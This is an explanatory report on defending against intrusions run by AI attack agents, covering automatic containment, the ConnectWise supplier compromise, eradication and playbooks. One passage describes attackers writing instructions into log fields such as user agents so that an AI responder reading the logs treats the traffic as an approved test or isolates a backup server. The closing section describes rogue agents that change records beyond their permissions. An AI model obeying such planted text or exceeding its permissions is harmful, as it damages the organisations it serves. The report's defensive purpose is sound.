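*L* is also easy to overstate because it includes only the loss that the action prevents, not the total damage from an attack. If agents find another route half the time after the company isolates the server, *L* falls to $250,000 and the threshold rises to about 7%.

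The chance that an alert is real is uncertain too. If attacks are ten times rarer than assumed, the alert with a 13% chance of being real has only a 1.5% chance, which no longer justifies isolating the server.

A dollar figure doesn't capture the hospital's most important concern, which is injury to patients. A doctor who can't see a patient's allergies may give the wrong drug, and the hospital may not want to put a price on that. It could instead forbid automatic isolation of any system whose loss could injure someone. It should then have a person on call who can decide within minutes whether to isolate such a system, since a real ransomware attack on it could also injure patients.

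### Objections to automatic containment

#### It can cause the outage it is meant to prevent

An automatic rule that misfires can do as much damage as an intruder. The formula also covers only one false shutdown at a time, but a faulty detection update might flag every laptop in a company within a minute. That would do far more damage than the same number of separate shutdowns, because nobody would have a working computer to fix the others with.

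A limit on the number of actions guards against this. For example, after isolating 20 machines in ten minutes, the software could stop isolating machines and call a senior person to decide whether to continue. A real attack might also reach 20 machines that quickly, so the software should keep ending sessions and revoking stolen keys while it waits for an answer.

New rules can start in a mode that records what they would have done without doing it. After a month, the company might see, for example, that a rule would have disconnected the payroll server twice, and find out why. Staff also learn in advance what depends on the system, which can shorten the decision to shut it down. Florian Roth, quoted by Zorz, says that decision can take an hour.

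Some companies may want automatic actions to expire, so that a machine returns to the network after an hour unless an analyst confirms the alert. This shortens the disruption from a false alarm, but it also gives a real intruder the machine back if the analyst is asleep. Expiry makes sense for a system that is dangerous to stop, but a laptop is better left isolated until morning.

#### Attackers can trigger it on purpose

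If software disables any account after ten wrong passwords, an attacker can disable every administrator's account by entering wrong passwords. Storm-0940's password guessing mostly produced lockouts, apparently by accident, but another group could cause them deliberately just before an attack to keep defenders from signing in.

The best protection is to choose triggers that an outsider can't fake. Anyone on the internet can send a wrong password or put "artex" in a user agent, but using a decoy key from inside the network requires access to the network. An intruder could use the decoy to make the company isolate its backup server, but only by using it from that server, which the intruder would already control and the company should isolate anyway. For wrong passwords, slowing down or blocking the source does less harm than disabling the account, although it works poorly when the guesses come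 from hundreds of addresses.

Defenders also need a way to sign in that automatic rules can't block. Many organisations keep one or two emergency administrator accounts for this purpose, with the hardware keys in a safe. These accounts are attractive targets because no rule disables them, so any sign-in to one should immediately alert several people.

#### Revoked tokens can keep working

Many services that accept temporary tokens don't check whether the issuing system has revoked them, so a one-hour token can keep working for most of an hour after it is revoked. That is long enough to run about 270 commands at the rate Huntress measured. Similarly, on Windows networks, the tickets that prove a user has signed in can stay valid for hours after staff disable the account.

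Short token lifetimes reduce the gap. Some cloud platforms can also refuse every token issued before a chosen time. The intruder's copies then stop working, and legitimate programs request new tokens. This fails if the intruder can request new tokens too, so staff have to cut off the compromised machine or identity at the same time. If a service has no such feature, staff can remove the identity's permissions at the database or storage system, or isolate the machine using the token.

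None of this stops an intruder who has stolen the key that signs the tokens. The FBI has seen ARTEX intruders forge an administrator's token and steal the central key of a Windows network. An intruder with such a key can make new credentials faster than anyone can revoke them. Replacing the signing key affects every user, so a senior person should decide whether to do it.

#### AI can make the wrong decision

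Cisco Talos thinks AI can greatly improve the speed and scale of defenders' response. The NCSC is more cautious about giving defenders' agents as much freedom as attackers give theirs. Its post opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that "all defensive problems are political problems". Containment is a good example, because isolating a machine takes one click but getting its owner to accept the interruption is difficult.

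The automation the FBI recommends does not require AI. A fixed rule can revoke a key when someone uses a decoy, and it will do the same thing every time. An AI model is more useful when the evidence is spread across several logs, but its output is harder to predict and an attacker may be able to influence it.

Attackers can write some of the text in logs, such as user agents, file names and account names. An attacker could use a user agent to tell an AI responder that the traffic is an approved test or that it should isolate the backup server. An AI responder that reads logs therefore falls under the FBI's rule that tools reading untrusted information need human validation before they change settings. This limits the FBI's own advice on automatic containment. Defenders can follow both if fixed rules trigger the automatic actions and a person approves anything the AI proposes after reading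 the logs.

In the guidance that DIGIT summarises, the NCSC also tells organisations to combine prompts with technical and operational controls. For example, the model's account could have permission only to isolate laptops. The model would then have no access to the backup server, even if it followed the attacker's instruction.

AI can also help without deciding anything. It can collect the relevant log entries, list the programs that use a stolen key and draft the message to the system's owner. If this shortens a check from 20 minutes to five, the company can leave more decisions to people.

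### Rehearsing the procedure

CISA's phrase "preapproved and tested" means that containment steps need testing as well as approval. CISA wants organisations to exercise their playbooks regularly for four kinds of incident: attacks on public-facing systems, compromised identities, abuse of the permissions in programming interfaces, and exposed keys or passwords. It doesn't set target times or say how to score an exercise.

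A company can start with a discussion around a table. Someone reads out an alert and asks who may disconnect the billing server, and the group often discovers that the only person with that authority is on a plane. A live drill on test accounts and spare machines then shows whether the technology works:

1. Give a tester a working account, a temporary token and a few ways back in, such as an extra SSH key and a new account. Tell the person who runs the drill, but not the analysts on duty.
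2. At a time when few people are at work, have the tester use a decoy key. Start the clock.
3. Let the automatic actions run and let the staff respond as they normally would.
4. Have the tester try every credential and connection once a minute until all of them fail or the drill ends.
5. Capture the isolated machine's memory and disk, then reverse every action and check that the services work.

Suppose that in the first drill the security console shows the account disabled and the machine isolated after two minutes. But the tester's token keeps working until minute 16, long enough for an agent to issue about 72 commands. The extra SSH key, which the tester created two days earlier, still works at the end of the drill, so an intruder would still have a way in. Releasing the machine from isolation takes three hours because nobody on shift has permission to do it.

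The following measures would reveal those problems. They follow from the purpose of the drill and are not an official standard.

| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Time to cut-off | From the first suspicious event until the last of the tester's credentials fails |
| Completeness | Share of the tester's ways back in that the procedure closed |
| Side effects | Number of other services that stopped or slowed down |
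| Time to reverse | From the decision to restore a service until its users can work normally |
| Evidence | Whether investigators can read the memory capture, disk image and logs |
| False activations | Automatic actions against harmless activity each month, outside drills |

A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. A procedure that failed a quarter of the time would still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time. Small automatic tests can run every week. For example, a test could use a decoy key from a spare laptop and check that the laptop loses its connection. Full drills take more staff time and might run every three months, with a different system and a different person on duty each time.

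Eichenbaum also wants exercises that test whether operators can keep essential services running during a breach. The water utility could disconnect its office network for an hour and check whether the pumps keep running. If they stop because they depend on a forgotten office server, staff should correct the one-page list before anyone relies on it at night. The company should also update its estimate of *C* after each drill. If restoring the file server takes a day and costs $100,000 instead of $20,000, the threshold for isolating it automatically rises from 4% to about 17%.

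## Investigating, evicting the attacker and restoring systems

An intruder may still have ways back in after containment, such as the extra SSH key in the drill above. Investigators have to find everything the agents touched, remove what they left behind and decide when each system can return to service. Kutscher warns that this work becomes costlier and more complex the longer an intruder goes undetected. Reporting on the Mandiant and GTIG post includes no specific eviction steps attributed to them, so most of the advice below comes from Huntress, Microsoft and ConnectWise's own recovery.

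### Separating attempts from successes

Agents try many things in parallel on many systems, and most attempts fail, so investigators can start with the attempts that the systems accepted. If agents made 6,000 attempts and each took ten minutes to investigate, investigating them all would take 1,000 hours. If the systems accepted only 120, investigating those first would take 20 hours.

The system's reply doesn't always show whether an attempt worked, though. Some websites return their home page for any unknown address and record a success, so a search for hidden directories can look like 500 successful requests. A failed sign-in can also be serious, because if it stopped only at the second factor, the intruder has the right password. The FBI saw ARTEX test stolen cloud permissions with a "dry run" option, which checks whether a command would work without running it. Amazon's cloud returns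 an error even when the command would work, so investigators have to read the type of error.

It helps to sort findings by how far the intruder got:

| Finding | Typical evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | A refused request or sign-in | Replace any genuine credential the intruder used |
| Access | An accepted sign-in or a newly issued token | Treat everything the credential could read as possibly exposed |
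| Change | A new account, key, role or file | Remove it and find out what the intruder did with it |
| Theft | Downloads of mail or files, or large outgoing transfers | Identify the data and the people it concerns |

The best place to start is with the changes the intruder made, because each one proves that the intruder had access. Investigators can then trace the credential behind each change and list every system where it was used. An agent that finds a database password will probably try it everywhere, so searching by credential is faster than examining 300 machines in turn.

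Investigators sometimes obtain records from the attacker's console. These are useful leads, but agents can report false successes, so investigators should check the records against the victim's logs.

### Preserving evidence

Staff should copy evidence before they delete or rebuild anything, beginning with whatever will disappear first:

1. The memory of isolated machines, and any containers or temporary cloud machines that the platform might remove automatically.
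2. Logs that are about to expire. Some cloud services keep sign-in records for only a few weeks.
3. Current lists of accounts, roles, SSH keys and application credentials, with the date each was created.
4. Disk images, including the web shells and remote-access tools themselves.

The copies belong where the company's ordinary administrator accounts can't reach them. Investigators also need to convert all times to one time zone and note any clock that is wrong. When an agent makes several changes in five minutes, a clock that is three minutes off can make them appear in the wrong order.

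### Tracing an intrusion through a supplier

The ConnectWise compromise shows how hard it is to determine the extent of an attack when the stolen credential belongs to a supplier. Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026) explains that attackers obtained a credential from within the supplier's infrastructure. The credential let them bypass the usual user login by using a client assertion, a signed statement that proves an application's identity. Resetting every employee's password would not affect the stolen credential.

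The credential was powerful because a backup service must read mail, files and directory data to copy them, and needs write access to restore them. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), a summary of Huntress' investigation, says anyone holding the credential had the same access to every customer that had approved the application.

#### What customers could check

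Customers first had to find out whether they had the application. Robert Cioffi, whose company manages IT for other businesses, remembered using it on a couple of projects. His team assumed they had a problem, then ruled it out within several hours, according to Burke (2026), *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact*. His company now audits the applications registered in each customer's tenant.

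Customers that had the application could check where it had signed in from. Its legitimate traffic normally came from private addresses in Microsoft's cloud. On 15 October, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, its access requests came from a commercial hosting company's address and moved from one customer to the next every few seconds.

In one tenant, the activity began earlier, at 03:44 UTC, when a related ConnectWise application assigned itself the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Microsoft's cloud directory. A script then added new secrets, valid until 2028, to two other applications, one a tool for managing customers' IT and the other Huntress' own security product. The sequence took about five minutes.

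The sign-ins from the hosting address began about two and a half hours after these changes, and the log had no source address for the changes. Huntress therefore didn't attribute the changes and the sign-ins to the same operator. A customer that searched only for the known address would have missed the new secrets. Huntress advised checking every application, starting with security and management tools, for credentials added since 13 October, when password guessing from the same address had begun elsewhere.

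IntelFusions also relays Huntress' advice to disable the ConnectWise application but not delete it, because deleting it would remove the customer's approval, which would have to be granted again later. Disabling it paused backups but left existing ones intact. Customers also had to remove any administrator role they hadn't granted.

None of these checks could rule out theft. In the one audit log it reviewed in detail, Huntress found no sign that the intruder had accessed mail or files, but reading directory data through Microsoft's programming interface leaves no audit trail. Investigators can therefore tell such a customer only that the intruder had access and may have read the directory.

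#### What ConnectWise could see

ConnectWise reported "no successful threat activity" in its own environments (McCallion, 2026, *ConnectWise breach*). That is hard to reconcile with the theft of a credential from its infrastructure, unless the statement excludes that theft. But ConnectWise's systems could look normal while attackers were inside its customers' tenants. Its chief technology officer, David Raissipour, told Kovar that the company couldn't see those tenants because an impostor could connect to them directly.

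Palmer (2026) reported in *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* that ConnectWise suspended three services while it investigated whether attackers had full access to customers through stolen tokens. It also revoked its own access to customers' tenants, which made the stolen credential useless. But Raissipour cautioned, "That does not mean partners are safe." An intruder could already have created other accounts or raised their privileges.

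Microsoft likewise said that credentials added to other applications can "remain active as a backdoor" after the supplier has dealt with the original one, so each customer needed its own investigation. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) reports that ConnectWise ran training sessions every two hours, day and night, to show its partners what to look for.

#### Were 2,250 customers breached?

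The FBI's alert exists in two versions. The FBI's document of 13 November says the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. A reproduction published on 19 November, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" that many tenants.

The evidence supports the wording "attempted sign-ins". The FBI cites Microsoft for the compromise, but Microsoft said only that the group attempted to access more than 2,250 tenants. Kapko reports that Microsoft also cautioned that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean the group accessed or stole data. The rest of the reproduced text closely matches the original, so the FBI probably revised the sentence, although it doesn't appear to have announced a correction.

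Huntress has the best public count of successful sign-ins. It reviewed sign-ins at more than 10,000 tenants with ConnectWise applications. More than 1,000 had activity from the attackers' infrastructure, and in more than 300 of those the sign-in appeared to succeed, up from the 162 Huntress had confirmed on 16 October. The number of breaches may be lower. Huntress analyst Jonathan Semon told Burke that some of these tenants didn't have the application, so a sign-in recorded as successful didn't always give the attackers access.

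If the same 30% of sign-ins succeeded across all 2,250 tenants, the total would be about 675. This is a rough guess, because Huntress' customers may not be typical.

### The eradication checklist

The footholds below come from the FBI's alert. The order is based on how the systems depend on one another and is not official advice.

| Order | Foothold | What to remove or replace | Why new passwords alone fail |
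|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote-access tools | Rebuild the machine from clean software and replace every credential stored or used on it | The tool keeps running and may record the new passwords |
| 2 | Web shells | Rebuild the web server, fix the flaw that let the intruder in and replace the server's stored credentials | The shell accepts commands without a company login |
| 3 | New SSH keys | Delete unknown keys from every server and from the cloud account | The key works without a password |
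| 4 | New administrator accounts | Disable them, save their records, then delete them and any rights they granted | The intruder already has a separate account |
| 5 | Credentials added to applications | Delete the unknown ones, replace the legitimate ones and remove excessive roles | The application signs in without a user |
| 6 | Forged login tokens | Replace the signing key and end all sessions | The intruder can make tokens without signing in |
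| 7 | Stolen domain keys | Reset the Windows domain's central key twice | The intruder can impersonate any user in the domain |
| 8 | Stolen passwords | Reset them from a clean machine, administrators first | They work only after the steps above |

Changing passwords first is quick, but it may expose the new ones if the intruder's remote-access tools are still in place. For example, an administrator who signs in to a database server with such a tool on it may give the intruder the new password.

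Several of the footholds are easy to remove only partly. Deleting an SSH key from a cloud console may leave a copy on servers that are already running. An administrator account may exist only in a web application's database, in which case it won't appear in the company directory. The FBI mentions accounts created with an administrator flag, which may be of this type.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, then acted through those applications inside the owners' tenants. Replacing an exposed secret does not help if the developer saves the new one in the same public file. Switching to short-lived credentials removes the permanent secret.

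Attackers can forge tokens in two ways that need different repairs. In one of the FBI's cases, intruders used authentication keys that nobody had replaced, so new keys would solve the problem. In another, the application accepted unsigned login statements, which new keys wouldn't fix. Developers would have to make the application reject them.

#### The domain key

A Windows domain has a central key that protects the tickets users receive when they sign in. Anyone who steals it can forge a ticket for any user, including an administrator. The directory keeps both the current key and the previous one and accepts tickets made with either, so the stolen key still works after a single reset.

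Staff usually wait about ten hours, the normal lifetime of a ticket, between the two resets so that legitimate users aren't cut off. During a live attack, that delay also gives the intruder more time. A company that has seen forged tickets may prefer to do the second reset as soon as the first has reached every domain controller, even though some people and services will have to sign in again.

The method the FBI describes for stealing this key can also copy the stored password data of every account in the domain. If it succeeded, every domain password needs replacing, including service account passwords that nobody has changed for years.

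#### Doing it in one session

The order in the table can't resolve every dependency. An intruder with an administrator's password can steal the new domain key, and an intruder with the old domain key can steal the new administrator passwords. The same problem arises in the cloud, where an application with an administrator role can create accounts and an administrator can add credentials to applications.

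Defenders can break this cycle by keeping the intruder cut off while they replace everything in one planned session. To do this, they isolate the domain controllers from all but a few clean machines and reconnect nothing until every replacement is finished.

The FBI's alert points to a few more items for the same session:

- Cloud machines that the intruder launched with powerful roles, and any fixed addresses reserved for them.
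- Local administrator passwords that the intruder read from the directory.
- Service-account passwords that the intruder could guess offline from captured tickets.
- Delegation settings that let one machine act on behalf of other users.

Agents can leave many more footholds than a person would, including some they never used. Comparing the current accounts, keys and roles with a list from before the attack will find these footholds even when they don't appear in the logs. Companies without such a list will have to ask the owner of each account, key and role to confirm that it is legitimate.

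### Restoring from backups

Restoring a full backup made after the break-in can also restore the intruder's access. Suppose an intruder enters on 1 October and the company notices on 15 October, 14 days being the median time to detection. Restoring everything from 30 September would be safer but would lose two weeks of work. It is usually better to rebuild the servers from clean software and restore only the data from the latest good backup.

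Staff also need to check the data they restore. If the intruder created an administrator account in the customer portal's database, restoring that database brings back the account. An old copy of the company directory can also bring back disabled accounts and stolen keys, so staff have to disable those accounts and replace those keys again afterwards. They should do the first restore on an isolated network and check that the data is complete and usable.

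For ConnectWise's customers, the backup service was itself the attackers' way in. Anyone who needed those backups during the 11-day suspension might not have been able to use them. A second copy that doesn't depend on the same supplier or administrator accounts protects against this.

ConnectWise's own recovery was understandably slow. Cloud Backup consists of more than 4,000 services in Microsoft's cloud, and Raissipour told Burke that the company had to replace certificates before bringing them back. According to Kovar, ConnectWise also replaced all service keys, reviewed its code for flaws, added monitoring and required two-factor login even for test accounts. It then watched the system for several days before letting customers in.

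A few partners who urgently needed archived data re-enrolled first and confirmed that backups and restores worked. Everyone else could then re-enrol. ConnectWise held back the services that warn about missed backups, since they would have sent hundreds of thousands of messages at once. The last delay came from Microsoft, which took a couple of extra days to verify the new application. ConnectWise had registered it under its own name instead of SkyKick, the product's old name.

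Other companies can copy this sequence. They might restore the login system first, since everything else depends on it, and then one important service for a small group of users. If an alert appears, they only have to disconnect that one service again.

### Reporting to authorities

Reporting an intrusion early can help other victims. FBI Director Kash Patel said the Countershift campaign should "streamline reporting" so that people who can respond learn of intrusions quickly. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Zurier that if the FBI sees the same thing at three companies, the fourth should hear about it while it can still act. Agents are attacking hundreds of organisations in days, so a report made after a month-long investigation comes too late to warn other targets.

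A first report can be short, since investigators can update it later. It should give the time of the first known activity, the addresses and labels the company saw, the type of credential involved and any supplier whose other customers may be at risk. It should also list attempts, confirmed access and suspected theft separately, because readers will repeat whatever number they see. The 2,250 figure shows how easily attempted sign-ins are mistaken for breaches.

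Notifying regulators and customers is a separate duty, with deadlines that vary by country and industry. Some start when the company learns of the breach, before it has finished investigating. Cioffi told Burke that companies under compliance rules would have to notify their customers if data had left their systems, and that working out the effects could take weeks or months. If the logs don't show whether the intruder took data, a lawyer should help decide what to disclose, because missing records aren't evidence that nothing was taken.

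### Testing whether eviction worked

Staff can test most of the checklist directly. They should run these tests before reconnecting systems and again a few days later:

- Try every recovered password, SSH key, application secret and token. All of them should fail.
- Present a login token and a Windows ticket issued before the keys changed. Systems should reject both.
- Repeat the original break-in safely, with an authorised tester, to check that the entry point is closed.
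- Compare accounts, keys, roles and scheduled tasks with the approved list. Anything that has reappeared suggests a surviving foothold.
- Place new decoys near the systems the intruder reached, since the intruder may recognise the old ones.

These tests cover only the footholds that investigators know about, so the company has to keep monitoring for others. A few days without malicious activity are only weak evidence that the intruder is gone. Raissipour said ConnectWise had seen no malicious activity since 17 October, 11 days before the service returned. If an intruder used a surviving foothold at random, on average once every ten days, the chance of seeing nothing in 11 days would still be 33%. After 30 days it would fall to 5%. If the intruder returned on average only once a month, reaching 5% would take about 90 days.

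Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that sells a Microsoft 365 management platform, told Burke that some breached tenants "don't realize it yet". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is realistic because secrets valid until 2028 would let an intruder wait. Companies that found such secrets should keep the extra monitoring in place for months, even if the first few weeks are quiet.

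## How the advice compares with existing incident-response playbooks

The guidance recommends isolating machines, replacing stolen keys and watching for returning intruders, all of which responders were doing long before ARTEX appeared. An organisation that already has a playbook can therefore keep most of it. The containment chapter needs the most revision, because older playbooks allow more time for consultation and observation than a three-hour attack leaves.

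### The playbooks in use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rewrote its general incident-response guide, SP 800-61, in April 2025. The previous version dates from 2012, when incidents were relatively rare and a response usually took a day or two. The new version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), says that incidents are now frequent and that recovery often takes weeks or months. It leaves out the detailed instructions because the details change too often for one document to keep up. Instead, it lists outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Some items are recommendations, which organisations should follow, and others are "considerations", which they should think about following. The guide refers readers to CISA for examples of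 procedures.

CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) are for civilian federal agencies, although CISA suggested that later editions might suit other organisations. One playbook covers incidents and the other covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The incident playbook still uses the phases of NIST's 2012 guide: preparation, detection, containment, eradication and recovery, and a review afterwards.

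Even before ARTEX, Mandiant's Kutscher was telling security teams to "restructure response playbooks" so that routine malware alerts get urgent attention. But CISA's incident playbook does not apply to common malware on a single machine if it is unlikely to cause serious national harm. An agency could follow CISA's playbook and still give low priority to an alert that Mandiant would treat as urgent.

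### Who may act, and whether to watch first

None of the three names one person who must approve containment. Nelson and colleagues write that senior leaders may have the authority to decide on high-impact actions, such as shutting down a critical service. They expect each organisation's policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and recommend giving responders the authority their duties require. An organisation that followed this advice in 2025 already has much of what CISA now recommends.

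In 2021 CISA told agencies to designate an incident manager, but it didn't specify in its containment chapter who within the agency approves containment. Agencies must report incidents to CISA within an hour of identifying them and work closely with CISA to contain major ones. CISA then has an hour to reply with a tracking number and a risk rating. It doesn't tell agencies to wait for the rating, but an official who waited could lose two hours of a three-hour attack.

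Kutscher doesn't discuss approval, though his advice to clean up infected machines early leaves little time to ask anyone.

Defenders have good reason to watch an attacker before acting, because closing one way in too early reveals that they have noticed, and the attacker can switch to another they haven't found. CISA therefore advised agencies to avoid "tipping off" the attacker and, for example, to telephone the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them. It also told agencies to consider the risk of leaving the attacker in place while they worked out the full extent of the intrusion. It let only advanced security teams divert the attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could study what the attacker did.

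In NIST's 2025 guide, Nelson and colleagues still allow observation but warn more strongly about its risks. They recommend balancing a quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. A deliberate delay "can be dangerous", they write, because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems, and responders should consult the legal department before using a sandbox. Kutscher's advice leaves almost no time for observation, at least in the criminal intrusions it concerns.

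### Phase by phase

The new advice in this table comes from CISA's November alert, the FBI and Unit 42. The markings are a judgement about the texts, and readers can check them against the short quotations.

| Phase and measure | Existing playbooks | New advice | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation: fix exploited flaws | CISA: "in a timely manner" | CISA: follow BOD 26-04, with deadlines as short as three days | Same but faster |
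| Preparation: write and rehearse playbooks | Nelson and colleagues: cover "the most common types of incidents and threats" | CISA: "regularly exercise" playbooks for AI-run attacks | Unchanged |
| Detection: look for behaviour | CISA: use "patterns and behaviors" | CISA: look for "high-volume bursts of activity" | Unchanged |
| Detection: centralise logs | Nelson and colleagues: "constantly transfer the log data" to a few servers | CISA: use a separate platform and "protect from tampering" | Unchanged |
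| Containment: settle who may act | Nelson and colleagues: leaders "may have decision-making authority" | CISA: named users take "preapproved and tested containment actions" | Same but faster |
| Containment: isolate machines automatically | Nelson and colleagues: consider letting software "automatically perform some containment actions" | FBI: configure isolation to "execute automatically" | Same but faster |
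| Containment: revoke credentials automatically | Nelson and colleagues: examples cover malware, computers and containers | FBI: configure revocation to "execute automatically" | New |
| Containment: watch or act first | CISA: weigh "the risk of allowing the adversary to persist" | FBI: act automatically, then review | New |
| Investigation: preserve evidence | CISA: "capture a memory and disk image" | CISA: "rapidly preserve forensic evidence" | Same but faster |
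| Eradication: close every way in | CISA: plans "well formulated and coordinated before execution" | Unit 42: "synchronized containment" | Same but faster |
| Recovery: restore clean systems | Nelson and colleagues: "restoring systems from clean backups" | CISA: no recovery steps in the alert | Unchanged |
| Reporting: tell the authorities | CISA: "within 1 hour of incident determination" | FBI, quoted by Zurier: "streamline reporting" | Same but faster |

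Only two of the twelve measures are new, and both concern containment. Nelson and colleagues already list automatic action, but only as a consideration, and their examples are quarantining malware, moving a computer to an isolated network and stopping an infected container. None of these would stop an intruder who signs in with a stolen software key and installs nothing, but automatically revoking the key would.

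Some of the other markings are debatable. CISA now wants playbooks specific to attacks that use these frameworks, which could count as new, although the incident types it lists, such as exposed credentials, are older than the frameworks. The eradication measure counts as faster because Unit 42 wants defenders to close all known routes during containment, whereas CISA's 2021 playbook leaves much of this coordination to the next phase, after defenders have accounted for every way attackers could get back in.

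In 2021 CISA described fake accounts and decoy data as options for agencies with advanced defences. Simple decoys are now worthwhile for organisations with much less expertise, because attackers use AI agents that try every credential they find.

### The case for existing practice

Geller (2026) reports in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* that CISA recommends the same protections with greater urgency because the attackers' techniques are familiar. CISA's resources include an alert from Britain's NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The NCSC said in November that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

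The best argument for this view is that extra attempts don't help an attacker if the weakness is gone. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, by Justin Elze, argues that the frameworks don't need novel exploits because persistence and volume get results. If each attempt is independent and has a 0.1% chance of success, a person who makes 20 attempts succeeds about 2% of the time, while an agent that makes 2,000 succeeds about 86% of the time. If defenders cut the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the agent still succeeds about 18% of the time, whereas removing the weakness cuts its chance to zero.

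Evidence from investigations supports the argument. Markovic's report describes already-patched flaws, and Dekel and Fakterman of Palo Alto Networks found agents using standard tools. Mandiant's 2025 investigations predate ARTEX, but Kutscher concludes from them that the vast majority of successful intrusions came from "fundamental human and systemic failures". A company would therefore misjudge the threat if it spent its budget on an AI product but left an administrator page open to the internet.

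Darren Guccione of Keeper Security makes this point to Zurier: "We cannot layer defensive AI onto a broken foundation". He recommends tighter control of privileged accounts. His company sells products for this, but CISA, which has no commercial interest, also recommends least privilege.

### The case for structural change

Palo Alto Networks has been warning about AI-assisted attacks since the summer. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reports the company's view that organisations are unprepared for what is coming. *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries* (Jones, 2026) describes its warning that AI-assisted attacks are outpacing modern defences. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports that by December the company's researchers were saying security teams would need structural changes to handle the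 workload. Palo Alto Networks sells incident response and AI defence services, so it benefits if customers believe these warnings.

The argument is still serious, and NIST's own history supports it. Nelson and colleagues explain that treating incident response as a separate team's occasional job was realistic when incidents were rare, narrow and quick to fix. They reorganised the guide after incidents became more frequent, damaging and complex. If attacks again become much more frequent, another reorganisation may be reasonable even if every technique is familiar.

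The speed of attacks strengthens this argument. The attack in Unit 42's case lasted under 10 hours, so a playbook that scheduled a review meeting for the next morning would have failed even if every step was correct.

Organizations never follow good practice completely, as Verizon's patching figures show. Some attacks don't depend on the victim's mistakes at all. ConnectWise's customers, for example, could have patched everything and still faced an intruder using their supplier's credential.

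### Where the two sides really differ

Both sides agree on much of the evidence. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security, who wants automated containment, told Zurier that AI hasn't fundamentally changed how attackers break in. He thinks it has changed the economics, speed and scale, and CISA says almost the same. In practice, the two sides differ on staffing, approval rights and whether defenders can still watch an attacker before containing the attack.

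#### Staffing

CISA's alert includes training tasks for response teams but no advice on their size. Whether the teams need to grow depends on how many attacks preventive measures stop.

Suppose a company has two investigators who can each spend 30 hours a week on incidents. Three incidents a week, at 15 hours each, take up 45 of their 60 hours. If the number of incidents doubles, they need 90 hours, so the backlog grows by 30 hours a week. After a month, the backlog equals two full weeks of the team's work, and intruders remain in the systems that nobody has investigated.

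Better prevention could solve this. If attacks grew tenfold but good practice stopped 90% of them, the team would be back to three incidents a week. This is the strongest argument against the call for structural change, but it applies only to a company that actually stops 90%. A company that stops 60% would have 12 incidents a week, which would take 180 hours to investigate.

No public data shows how much a typical company's workload has grown, and counts of ARTEX consoles don't measure it. A company can track its own workload by recording how many incidents it opens each week and how long each one waits before someone starts on it. Growing waits are better evidence of a staffing problem than a vendor's forecast.

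More staff may be hard to find. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Zurier that he expects demand and pay for experienced people to rise sharply over the next few months. He hopes employers will also hire recent graduates. Graduates could take over evidence collection and routine alerts fairly soon, though a company would probably not want one deciding alone whether to shut down its payment system.

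#### Approval rights

The dispute over approval is partly about what counts as a structural change. CISA describes its alert as a continuation of existing practice, but its advice on preapproved containment transfers power within an organisation, which in some companies is a bigger change than buying new software. For example, a sales director who could previously delay shutting down an ordering system would have to agree to the conditions in advance and then accept the responder's decision.

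Katmor wants to go further and complains that defenders are "still governing access at human speed". The FBI agrees with him on core actions, while CISA's wording lets organisations choose their own mix of automatic and human decisions. Whatever mix they choose, they have to rewrite any playbook that requires a manager's approval for every disconnection, because that rule would make both agencies' advice impossible to follow.

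#### Watching first

Agents weaken the case for watching an intruder before removing them, because agents can create footholds faster than investigators find them. Suppose an intruder has three footholds that the defenders don't know about, and investigators find six a day. If a human intruder adds one a day, the number of unknown footholds falls by five a day, so the defenders catch up in about 14 hours and can then remove everything at once. If an agent adds one an hour, or 24 a day, about 14 footholds remain unknown after the same 14 hours, and the number is still rising.

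If the defenders cut the intruder off first, the agent adds no more footholds, and they find the original three in about 12 hours. These rates are assumptions, and an agent may add all its footholds in the first ten minutes and then stop. Even then, watching would help the defenders little, because the records of those ten minutes already exist.

CISA's concern about tipping off the attacker still applies, since a partial response can make ARTEX agents change course within seconds. But synchronised containment addresses it better than waiting until responders know the full extent of the intrusion.

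The case for further observation is stronger in slow intrusions. Kutscher describes a "clear divergence" in 2025 between criminals who wanted immediate impact and spies who wanted to stay. Spies using the BRICKSTORM backdoor remained in networks for nearly 400 days. Watching them for one more day adds little to the intrusion and may reveal a foothold that would otherwise let them return.

A playbook could therefore make immediate containment the default and allow watching only under strict conditions. For example, a senior responder might approve 24 hours of observation if the intruder appears to have been present for months and the company can record all of the intruder's activity. The permission would end at once if the intruder touched a backup server, started copying data or began sending commands in bursts. The last condition matters because spies use ARTEX too, so a quiet intrusion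 can become a fast one overnight. Organisations without analysts working day and night shouldn't watch, because nobody would be there to notice the change.

### Incidents caused by an organisation's own agents

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published separate AI guidance that readers could easily confuse with the advice on attack frameworks. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that it contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents involving rogue AI agents.

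A rogue agent causes the incident itself, and no attacker needs to be involved. For example, a company might give an AI agent permission to order office supplies, and the agent might start changing supplier records it was never supposed to touch. An ARTEX agent that breaks into the same company is doing what its operator wants, so it isn't rogue in this sense.

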